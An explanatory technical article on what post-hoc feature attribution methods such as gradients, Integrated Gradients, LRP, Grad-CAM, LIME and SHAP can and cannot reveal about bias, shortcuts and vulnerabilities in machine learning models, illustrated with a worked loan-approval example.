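# What post-hoc feature attribution can and cannot reveal about bias and vulnerabilities in machine learning models

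## What attribution methods are asked to find

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining the outputs of machine learning models. A machine learning model is a function, fitted to examples, that takes a list of features as input and returns an output such as a probability or a category. For a given input, an attribution method gives each feature a score meant to measure how much that feature contributed to the output. In a bank's loan model, the features might be an applicant's income and debt. In an image classifier, they are pixels, and the scores usually appear as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. The best-known methods are SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients. All three are post hoc, meaning they work on a model after training and leave it unchanged.

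Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, define an attribution method as a function that takes a model f and an input x with d features and returns d scores, a₁ to a_d. They also point out an awkward fact about the task. There are d unknown scores and only one output to explain, so infinitely many sets of scores would fit. Each method picks one set by imposing extra conditions. A common condition is completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the difference between the output on x and the output on a baseline x′, a reference input chosen for comparison:

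a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d = f(x) − f(x′)

The baseline can also be a set of inputs, in which case their average output takes the place of f(x′).

### A loan model with three features

Suppose a bank's model estimates the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and the bank approves anyone above 0.50. The model's rule is simple enough to write down. It starts from 0.70. It subtracts 0.01 for every $2,000 by which income falls short of $40,000, 0.12 if existing debt exceeds $10,000, and 0.03 if the applicant lives in the east of the city. An applicant from the east with an income of $20,000 and debts of $15,000 gets 0.45, and a refusal. Measured against a baseline applicant with a better income, less debt and an address in the west, the scores come out like this:

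| Feature | Applicant | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual income | $20,000 | $40,000 | −0.10 |
| Existing debt | $15,000 | $5,000 | −0.12 |
| Neighbourhood | East | West | −0.03 |
| Model output | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.25 (sum) |

Each part of this rule acts on its own, so a reader can read the scores directly from it. This isn't possible with a large neural network, so attribution methods have to compute the scores, either from the model's gradients or by removing features and rerunning the model.

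These scores explain a single decision. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) calls such an explanation local, and reserves "global" for explanations that describe trends in a model's behaviour as a whole. A common way to get a global explanation from local ones is to average the sizes of the scores over many applicants, but this can hide what an auditor is looking for. If one applicant in ten lives in the east, the average size of the neighbourhood score is 0.003, which makes neighbourhood look negligible. Yet for an eastern applicant who would otherwise have got 0.52, neighbourhood turns a loan into a refusal. Averaging the signed scores is even riskier, because positive and negative scores cancel.

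### The defects people look for

People who use attributions to check a model are mostly worried about unequal treatment of groups, about shortcuts, or about vulnerabilities.

Unequal treatment concerns protected attributes, characteristics on which decisions should not depend. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, list race, sex, religion, disability status and place of birth among the categories that United States law recognises. Deleting the attribute from the model's inputs does not rule out unequal treatment, because other features can serve as proxies that carry information about the attribute. In the chapter's example, visiting pinterest.com in the United States had a small correlation with being female, far too small to identify anyone's gender, but a browsing history holds many such weak clues, and together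 they can support a fairly accurate guess. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call these clues redundant encodings. In the loan model, neighbourhood would be a proxy for race if the city were segregated.

People disagree about what counts as unequal treatment. One measure compares outcome rates, here the share of each group that gets a loan. Another compares error rates, which are the share of people who would repay that the bank refuses and the share of people who would default that it approves. Two groups can have equal error rates but different outcome rates. Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 80 would repay in group A and 50 in group B. If the bank approves 90% of those who would repay and 20% of those who would default in both groups, 76 people in group A get loans but only 55 in group B. Hardt and colleagues prefer to compare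 error rates because requiring equal outcome rates would let a bank approve qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the percentages matched.

Both measures compare groups. Fairness can also be assessed for one person, by asking whether the outcome would have changed if only the person's group had been different. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of a loan decision, which should stay the same if the applicant's race or gender were different and all other attributes remained constant. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) holds less constant, because its definition also changes whatever group membership causes.

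In their example, an insurer sets prices by the colour of the car. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also drive red cars more often, but are no more aggressive or accident-prone than anybody else. If an auditor changes the driver's recorded race but not the car's colour, the price stays the same, because race was never an input. But if the driver had belonged to another race all along, they might well have driven a blue car and been charged less. A test that edits one field and reruns the model can therefore miss a proxy such as car colour.

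A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task, so a model that relies on it fails when the cue changes. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's age from an X-ray of the hand. If a hospital tag on the images happens to go with one age group in the training data, the model can use the tag and neglect the bones. Shortcuts and proxies overlap, but a shortcut is a problem because it will stop working, while a proxy may keep predicting well and still be an objectionable basis for a decision.

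Vulnerabilities are weaknesses that ordinary test data may never expose. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. With a backdoor, the attacker interferes during training so that the model responds to a particular feature, the backdoor trigger, with a chosen wrong output. The trigger might be a small sticker in a photograph; without it, the model behaves normally. A model can also fail without an attacker if the data shift, as when a bank trains its loan model in years of low unemployment and then uses it in a recession.

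### Four questions about one refusal

Someone holding the table of scores for the refused applicant might have any of these questions in mind:

1. Which features moved this output away from the baseline?
2. What would happen to the output if a feature changed?
3. What did the model learn in training?
4. Is the model acceptable?

These questions are easy to confuse, and an attribution method may answer only the one about the baseline.

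Even that answer holds only for the baseline in the table. If the analyst had picked a baseline applicant with debts of $12,000 and changed nothing else, the baseline output would be 0.58, debt would score zero, and income and neighbourhood would account for the whole remaining gap of 0.13. Neither set of scores is mistaken. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that different baselines answer different questions, and that researchers go wrong only when they don't state the baseline or when they present scores that depend on it as canonical.

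The applicant wants to know how to get the loan. Although debt has the largest score, paying off $3,000 of it would not help, because the remaining $12,000 is still above the cut-off. Paying off $5,000 would raise the output to 0.57. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) calls what the applicant needs to know counterfactual model behaviour: the outputs of f as feature j ranges between x_j − δ and x_j + δ, for a chosen distance δ. A counterfactual test measures this directly by changing the feature, running the model again and recording how the output changes. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) similarly distinguishes "why" questions (the bank refused because income is $20,000) from "why not" questions, which ask how the decision could be changed.

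Another what-if question concerns the world outside the model, such as whether clearing the debt would make this person more likely to repay. Sarpong and Commey warn that standard attribution methods do not compute such causal effects, and that interpreting their output as causal is a widespread mistake. A counterfactual test on the model doesn't measure these effects either.

The model learned the entire rule, including the cut-off at $10,000 and the deduction for the east, but many other rules would give this applicant the same output and the same scores. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) bases a minimum standard on this observation. The test starts with all the models that a person considers possible and that output 0.45 for this applicant, then discards those that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation counts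 as informative if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of predictions on other applicants than the full set did. Finding out why the model has a deduction for the east requires looking at the training data.

Whether the deduction is acceptable depends on the law, on what living in the east stands for in that city, and on what else the bank could use. Attribution scores contain none of this information. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) argue in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that where a measure of a property already exists, such as a fairness or robustness metric, people should use it instead of trying to infer the property from a general-purpose explanation. They think explanations might help in working out why a model is unfair once a metric has shown that it is. Certification goes further and requires a proof that a stated property holds for every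 input in a stated set, which scores for a sample of inputs do not provide.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

So far the scores in the table have been correct, because we had the rule to check them against. Usually we don't, and then the scores can be wrong even about what moved the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its output. People often confuse the two.

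A method could give the refused applicant −0.13 for income, −0.12 for debt and zero for neighbourhood. These scores would still sum to −0.25 and pass the completeness check. A loan officer would find them sensible, but they would hide the only feature that matters in an anti-discrimination audit.

Choosing attribution methods by how reasonable their heatmaps look is more dangerous when searching for defects, because a defect is typically something a sensible person would not expect the model to use. A faithful saliency map of a broken X-ray model may look absurd, highlighting a corner of the film rather than the patient's bones. Choosing methods this way therefore tends to select those that conceal the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. They think this may be the worst case.

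An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose asking how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task or region of inputs, instead of classifying it as faithful or not. This is hard to measure. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests that rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions.

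### Confirming a defect and discovering one

Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis on X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. If a colleague had warned her about the tag, she would only need to confirm a suspected defect. She could take X-rays that carry the tag, compute attributions for the diagnosis associated with it, and check whether the tag gets high scores.

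Without the warning, she has to discover the defect herself, and more has to go right. Some of the images she inspects must contain the tag, and the attribution must be faithful enough to highlight it. She must then recognise the bright patch in the corner as a fault in the model, when she could just as easily mistake it for noise in the attribution method.

How much an auditor knows at the start depends on the defect. For unequal treatment, the law lists attributes to check but not their proxies. Someone who knows how a hospital labels its X-ray films can guess at likely shortcuts. Backdoors are the hardest case because the attacker chose the trigger and has good reason to keep it out of ordinary data. The auditor may have no input that contains the trigger, and without one even a perfectly faithful attribution would not reveal it.

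## Methods based on gradients and backward propagation

Gradient-based attribution methods require access to a neural network's weights, so they don't work on a model that a company offers only through an interface that returns outputs. A network computes its output layer by layer, and the software that trained it can run back through those layers to get the gradient, which is how fast the output rises or falls as each input changes. One backward pass covers every pixel of an image, so getting the gradient takes little computation.

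### The plain gradient

The simplest attribution is the gradient itself:

a_i = ∂f(x)/∂x_i

The gradient measures the effect of a very small change in a feature. In the loan model, an extra dollar of income adds 0.000005 to the refused applicant's output. A dollar more or less of debt changes nothing, because the deduction for debt is a step at $10,000 and this applicant owes $15,000. Debt therefore has a gradient of zero, although it accounts for the largest part of the gap from the baseline.

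Neural networks rarely contain such abrupt steps, but they have many flat regions. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the problem with a function equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1), which rises with x until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, even though x is the only input and lowering it to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

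Researchers call this saturation. It makes shortcuts harder to find, because a cue strong enough to determine the prediction by itself is likely to saturate. If a hospital tag on an X-ray would still determine the diagnosis at half its brightness, small changes to its pixels have no effect, so the gradient does not show that the model relies on the tag.

### Gradient times input, and SmoothGrad

Gradients also depend on units. Measuring income in thousands of dollars makes its gradient a thousand times larger. Multiplying by the feature's value removes this dependence:

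a_i = x_i · ∂f(x)/∂x_i

In a linear model, multiplying a feature's value by its gradient gives exactly what the feature adds to the output compared with a value of zero. If saturation makes the gradient zero, the product is still zero. A feature whose value is zero also scores zero, however the model uses it.

SmoothGrad tackles a different problem, which is that the gradients of an image classifier can fluctuate sharply between images that look identical to a person. It adds random noise δ to the input n times and averages the gradients:

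a_i = (1/n) · Σ_k ∂f(x + δ_k)/∂x_i

The result is the average slope in a neighbourhood of the input, whose size the analyst chooses. In the saturation example, a noisy copy of x = 2 has gradient 1 if the noise pushes it below 1, and gradient 0 otherwise. With normally distributed noise, the score is about 0.02 for a standard deviation of 0.5 and about 0.16 for a standard deviation of 1.

The smoother maps are better at showing where the model is sensitive than at showing whether a pixel raised or lowered the output. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, tested this on 1,000 photographs with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They removed and restored pixels in order of their scores and measured how the output changed. When they ranked pixels by the size of the score, SmoothGrad got 0.165 and Integrated Gradients 0.080, where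 higher is better. When they ranked only by evidence in favour of the class, SmoothGrad fell to 0.020 and Integrated Gradients stayed at 0.076. They also checked whether the signed scores of random sets of pixels predicted the effect of removing those pixels. Agreement was indistinguishable from zero for SmoothGrad and only 0.020 for Integrated Gradients.

One reason is that the sign of a gradient shows whether brightening a pixel would raise the output, not whether the pixel's current value supports the output.

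### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope all the way from a baseline to the input:

a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In practice, the analyst moves from the baseline x′ to the input x in small, equal steps, computes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the difference between input and baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

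For min(x, 1) at x = 2 with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. Other baselines give other scores:

| Baseline | Output on baseline | Average gradient up to x = 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row satisfies completeness. The score of 0 in the last row is also correct, because moving from 1.5 to 2 does not change the output.

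Completeness depends on the model's output changing without jumps. If an analyst applied Integrated Gradients to the loan model, debt would again score zero, because the slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. The scores would sum to −0.13, but the actual gap is −0.25. Comparing the two numbers is quick and would reveal this error, as well as an approximation that uses too few integration steps.

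For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. The formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a black pixel, so the pixel gets no score even if the model relies on it. Wang and colleagues point out that Integrated Gradients with this baseline fails to highlight the body of a black object. An auditor might still detect that a model relies on a white hospital tag in an X-ray, but would miss its reliance on a black sticker on a road sign. Zero is also a poor default for tabular data, where it often has a meaning of its own, such as when a loan applicant has no debt, which is a favorable attribute.

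Analysts have tried white, blurred and random images as baselines instead. Expected Gradients averages the scores over many baselines drawn from a chosen set, such as the training data. This avoids singling out one colour, but the scores still depend on the set. For example, a loan applicant may get different scores when compared with all customers than when compared with successful customers only.

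With several features, the scores depend on the path as well as its starting point. Sundararajan and colleagues consider min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Along the straight line, x₁ is the smaller feature, so it gets the whole score of 1. Changing one feature at a time and averaging over both orders gives each feature 1/2. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but concede that preferring one of these two results is somewhat subjective.

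The straight line from the baseline to the input can also pass through inputs unlike anything in the data. Murphy and Shrestha built functions with a bump in the output and moved the bump around, always keeping it far from the point they were explaining. Integrated Gradients scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line. Their own method, Reveal-IG, starts from a broad spread of possible inputs and gradually narrows it to the actual one. This reduced the effect but did not remove it. Reveal-IG also performed best on the tests that use the sign of the scores.

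*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) applies the gradient formulas to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. These coefficients describe an image's coarse shapes and fine textures separately, so the attribution can distinguish a model that uses an elephant's outline from one that uses its skin texture, even where the two overlap in the image.

### Changing the rules of the backward pass

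Guided backpropagation starts from the ordinary gradient computation but blocks part of the signal. The place where it does so is the ReLU, a common component of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An ordinary backward pass lets the signal through a ReLU only if the ReLU's input was positive. Guided backpropagation also requires the returning signal R to be positive:

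R_before = R_after if z > 0 and R_after > 0, otherwise 0

Here z is the input to the ReLU. The maps tend to look crisp, but it is hard to say what they measure. Wang and colleagues observe that the method cannot identify negative influences on the output. Its scores also depend on how the model is written, even when the function it computes is the same. For inputs of zero or more, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) both equal min(x, 1), but at x = 2 guided backpropagation gives x a score of 0 in the first version and 1 in the second. It is also among the methods that fail randomization tests, which check whether the map changes when the model's weights are scrambled.

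Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces the gradient with a kind of bookkeeping. Researchers first designed it for the pixels of image classifiers, where it became known for exposing models that relied on watermarks. It begins with the output as a quantity of "relevance" and hands this down layer by layer. Each neuron j divides its relevance R_j among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

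R_i = Σ_j (z_i w_ij / Σ_k z_k w_kj) · R_j

Here z_i is the value of neuron i and w_ij is the weight of its connection to neuron j. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron with a relevance of 8, they receive 6 and 2. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, except for the share assigned to constants built into the network. For example, in 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the ReLU outputs 0, so the constant 1 receives all the relevance and x receives none. In ReLU networks, this basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input, up to a scaling factor.

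### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM belongs to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns. Their last scanning layer produces a set of coarse grids A_1 to A_K, each recording where one learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score over that grid, then adds them up:

map = ReLU(Σ_k w_k A_k), where w_k is the average of ∂f_c/∂A_k

The output is a map of the regions containing patterns associated with the class f_c. It is easy to read, but for ResNet-50 and a standard input the grid has only 7 × 7 cells, each corresponding to a square of 32 × 32 pixels. Enlarging the grid produces smooth blobs but adds no detail, so a small hospital tag and the bone beside it may share a blob. The final ReLU removes evidence against the class. If a cell holds one pattern that contributes +1 and another that contributes −2, the map shows zero, as it would for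 an empty patch of background.

### From scores to a heatmap

Displaying the scores can lose more information than computing them. A colour pixel has three scores, for red, green and blue, and software must reduce them to one. The original gradient saliency map takes the largest absolute value. If the scores are +0.4, −0.4 and 0, this rule gives 0.4, while averaging gives 0 and makes the pixel vanish. Summing also gives 0, but it preserves completeness, whereas averaging divides the total by three.

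Taking absolute values discards the direction of the effect. A hospital tag that raised the predicted probability of arthritis looks the same as one that lowered it, though the two indicate different faults in the training data.

Rescaling an attribution map for display discards the size of its scores. Plotting software usually sets the highest score to full brightness, so a map whose largest score is 0.0001 can look exactly like one whose largest score is 0.5. Comparing maps from two patients by eye is therefore risky. One extreme pixel can also darken everything else, and analysts who clip extreme values to avoid this lose the size of those scores. An audit needs signed colours on a common scale, as well as the raw numbers and their sum.

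### Scoring the words in a prompt

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token such as "east" can't be increased by a small amount, so gradient methods work on its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the model. This yields one gradient for each number in the list. To get a single score for the token, an analyst can add up the absolute values of the gradients, which gives a score without a sign, or multiply each gradient by the corresponding number in the embedding and add the products, which gives gradient times input.

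The analyst also has to choose an output to explain, often the difference between the model's scores for two possible next tokens, such as "refuse" minus "approve". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses this approach to study failures by explaining why a model scored a wrong token higher than an alternative.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, tested such scores on about 29,000 sentences in which the model had to choose between a singular and a plural verb. A good attribution should point to the verb's subject. The table gives the share of correctly predicted sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

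| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| LRP | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Gradient times input did no better than chance on GPT-2. AttnLRP, a variant of LRP, was the best of these methods on Llama but not on GPT-2, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changed between model families. The test also assumes that when a model picks the right verb, it does so because of the subject. This is plausible, but a model could sometimes rely on another nearby noun instead.

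### LRP for transformers

LRP needs extra rules for transformers, the architecture of nearly all current language models. In a transformer's attention layers, each token collects information from other tokens as a weighted sum. LRP's basic rule covers only fixed weights, but here the model computes both the weights and the information. One variant, CP-LRP, treats the computed weights as fixed and assigns all the relevance to the information. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weights and the information, so it can also credit a token for directing attention elsewhere.

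When a method splits the score for a product equally between its two factors, the results can depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If the model multiplies 2 by 3 first, the numbers receive scores of 6, 6 and 12, but if it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same in both cases, and setting any one of the numbers to zero reduces the output by 24.

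In experiments with BERT on film reviews, CP-LRP's attributions matched the effect of removing single words better than AttnLRP's did, even though AttnLRP usually does better in tests that remove many words in order of importance. The best variant may depend on what the analyst wants to know.

A newer method, *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), runs the model once on the real prompt and once with the chosen tokens masked. During backward propagation, it replaces each gradient with the slope between the two runs. For min(x, 1) between 0 and 2, that slope is 1/2, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives 1, so saturation no longer hides the input's effect. The signed scores add up to the measured change in the log-probability of the model's response. However, DeltaTrace still splits products equally, and for 2 × 3 × 4 compared with a baseline of zeros it would give the same two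 conflicting sets of scores.

### When the model reasons before it answers

Many models now write out pages of reasoning before they answer. Suppose a bank gives such a model an applicant's file. The model writes that the applicant comes from a risky area, then calls the case high-risk, and ends with "refuse". An attribution for "refuse" may fall mostly on "high-risk", a word the model wrote itself, and hardly at all on the neighbourhood in the file. The scores may still be correct, but they treat the written reasoning as given, so they leave out the file's influence on that reasoning.

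Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, applied AttnLRP to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on questions that required finding several items in a long text. As the model's reasoning grew longer, the share of attribution scores assigned to the reasoning rose from about 80% to over 90%. The share of truly relevant prompt tokens that appeared among the top-scoring 10% of the prompt fell from 26% when the model answered directly to below 10% when it reasoned first, although it answered correctly both times.

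Their remedy, FlashTrace, first scores the prompt and reasoning tokens by their contribution to the answer, then repeats the attribution for the reasoning tokens that scored highly. If 90% of the first round's score fell on the reasoning, FlashTrace multiplies the second round's prompt scores by 0.9 and adds them to those from the first. On four tasks that involved following a chain of variable assignments, FlashTrace recovered 51% to 76% of the relevant tokens, compared with 17% to 23% for AttnLRP.

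That gain depends heavily on how one measures it. Liang and colleagues ran the same four tasks but counted tokens only within the main passage and allowed a larger selection on the two longest tasks. With these changes, AttnLRP recovered 71% to 85%, and FlashTrace 68% to 83%. So even when the prompt's share of the total shrinks, the ranking within the prompt may remain usable.

Evidence can also reach an answer by many weak routes. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, put the direct scores between all pairs of tokens in a matrix W and add up the paths of every length:

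R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + …

The factor γ sets the weight given to longer paths. In one example, the decisive evidence in a photograph was an officer's cap, which direct attribution ranked 164th of 176 image patches. Following only the strongest path raised it to 51st, and adding all paths raised it to 2nd. Across six sets of visual questions, the method also identified more of the tokens whose removal made the model's response less likely.

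DeltaTrace instead avoids the problem by explaining the probability of the whole response, including its reasoning. For the loan file, this would credit the neighbourhood for making the words "risky area" likely. It would also credit everything else that shaped the response, even if it shaped only reasoning that had no bearing on the refusal.

All three methods explain one response that the model has already written. If the file had given an address in the west, the model might have written different reasoning and based its decision on other grounds. To find out, an auditor has to change the address and have the model reason again from the start. This has to be done many times with each address, because the same prompt can produce different reasoning on each run.

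## Methods based on removing features: occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Removal-based methods replace some of an input's features, run the model again and compare the outputs. Unlike gradient-based methods, they need only the model's outputs, so they also work on models that can only be queried through an interface and on models without a useful gradient, such as decision trees. The methods differ in which features they remove together and in how they combine the results. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so all these methods have to put something in its place.

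### Occlusion

Occlusion, also known as feature ablation, removes one feature at a time:

a_i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

On an image, the analyst covers one patch at a time, for instance with a grey square, and records how far the probability of the class falls. In the loan model, replacing the applicant's debt of $15,000 with the baseline's $5,000 raises the output from 0.45 to 0.57, so debt scores −0.12. The jump at $10,000 gave debt a score of zero under Integrated Gradients, but occlusion captures the jump because it compares two outputs instead of using a slope.

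Occlusion goes wrong when features can stand in for each other. If an X-ray carries two hospital tags and either is enough to produce the diagnosis, covering one of them changes nothing, and both score zero. It also goes wrong when features work in combination. Consider this function, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0):

f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂

The output is 4, and replacing either feature with 0 reduces it to 1, so each feature scores 3. The scores add up to 6, although the output is only 4 above the baseline, because each score includes the whole combined term.

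### LIME

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", removes several features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works like this:

1. Split the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the "superpixels" of an image, which are patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many variants of the input by removing random selections of parts, and run the model on each.
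3. Give each variant a weight according to how close it is to the original.
4. Fit a simple linear model to the outputs. Its coefficients are the scores.

The linear model g minimises the weighted squared error over the variants z:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²)

Here z′ is a list with a 1 for each part present and a 0 for each part removed, D is a distance measure, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. LIME usually also limits the number of parts with nonzero scores so a person can read the result.

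The function above has four variants, with outputs 0, 1, 1 and 4. No linear model fits all four, so the scores depend on which variants weigh most. If D is the straight-line distance between the lists of ones and zeros, a linear model with an intercept gives:

| Width σ | Score of each feature | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.96 | 5.93 |
| 1 | 2.46 | 4.92 |
| 2 | 2.12 | 4.25 |

With a small σ, LIME nearly reproduces occlusion, because the variants that lack a single feature dominate the fit. None of the three rows satisfies completeness, which requires the scores to sum to 4. The model does not determine σ, so two analysts can get different scores for the same decision without either making a mistake.

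Ribeiro and colleagues point out two further limits. First, the chosen parts may be unable to represent what the model responds to. For example, no selection of superpixels can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". Second, if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no linear model that describes it faithfully. They suggest reporting how well the linear model fits the variants, which would at least show when the fit is poor.

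### The Shapley value

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It replaces LIME's adjustable weights with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In SHAP the features are the players, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. With d features in a set F, feature i scores:

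φ_i = Σ_{S ⊆ F∖{i}} [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i when all features are added in random order. The second is the change in output from adding feature i to S. So φ_i is the average change in output from adding feature i, over every possible order.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

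- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to v(F) − v(∅), which is completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two features that make the same change to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes v gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if v is the sum of two games, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

Lundberg and Lee use a slightly different list that includes consistency, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much to every set as before. They show that LIME's usual weights violate either consistency or completeness.

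These conditions constrain the scores only after someone has defined v. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) lists many published ways to define it and concludes that the uniqueness theorem is meaningless as a reason to prefer one set of scores. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) argues that even when Shapley values are computed exactly, they can credit features irrelevant to the prediction.

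### Interactions disappear into the scores

For f = x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂, adding x₁ first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding x₂ then raises it from 1 to 4. If x₂ is added first, it contributes 1 and x₁ contributes 3. Each feature's average contribution is therefore (1 + 3)/2 = 2, and the two scores add up to the output of 4. Integrated Gradients also gives each feature a score of 2.

The function 2x₁ + 2x₂ gets the same scores, but setting x₁ to 0 reduces its output from 4 to 2, whereas f falls from 4 to 1. Half of f's output comes from the combination of the two features, which the scores don't show.

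This matters in an audit because a model can treat a combination of characteristics badly while treating each one acceptably by itself. Suppose a loan model deducted 0.10 only from applicants who both live in the east and are self-employed. Measured against a baseline applicant who is neither, the Shapley value would give each feature −0.05, as if the model had two small separate deductions. To find the interaction, the analyst has to compute it directly:

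v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

For f this is 4 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 2, and for 2x₁ + 2x₂ it is 0. But thirty features have 435 pairs, and a search through them can still miss effects that need three or more features together.

### How KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP compute the scores

The exact formula needs the output for every set of features. That is 2^d sets, or over a billion for 30 features. KernelSHAP avoids most of this work by fitting a linear model, as LIME does, but with weights that Lundberg and Lee derived from the Shapley value:

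π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, a set of one or three has weight 1/4 and a set of two has weight 1/8. Unlike in LIME, small sets weigh as much as large ones, because they show what a feature does when few others are present. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty set and the full set. As Sarpong and Commey explain, KernelSHAP treats these two as hard constraints, so the intercept equals v(∅) and the scores add up exactly to the rest of the output. For f, the constraints are an intercept of 0 and scores that sum to 4. The two remaining sets both have output 1, and the closest fit gives each feature a score of 2.

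With more than a few features, KernelSHAP samples sets of features, so its scores vary from run to run. Checking completeness doesn't detect this error, because KernelSHAP forces the scores to add up correctly however few sets it samples. Repeating the calculation with different random sets helps estimate the noise. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) presents an unbiased variant whose errors are easier to analyse.

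TreeSHAP applies only to decision trees and models that combine them, such as random forests. It uses the structure of the trees to avoid running through every set of features. The original version, called path-dependent, moves down the tree one split at a time. If a split uses a feature that is present, it follows the input's own branch, and if the feature has been removed, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that went that way.

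Suppose a tree outputs 0.50 for applicants with debts above $10,000 and 0.80 for everyone else, and 40% of the training examples had such debts. Removing debt then gives an output of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.68, so an applicant with high debt gets a debt score of 0.50 − 0.68 = −0.18. TreeSHAP also has an interventional version, which takes the values of removed features from a set of background examples. The two versions can give different scores for the same tree, so naming TreeSHAP alone does not fully specify the method.

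### What replaces a removed feature

There are three common definitions of v(S), where x_S stands for the values of the features that remain:

- **Baseline:** replace the removed features with the values of one reference input.
- **Marginal:** draw the removed features from the data, ignoring x_S, and average the outputs. Many papers call this "interventional".
- **Conditional:** average the outputs over data points that match x_S. Many papers call this "observational".

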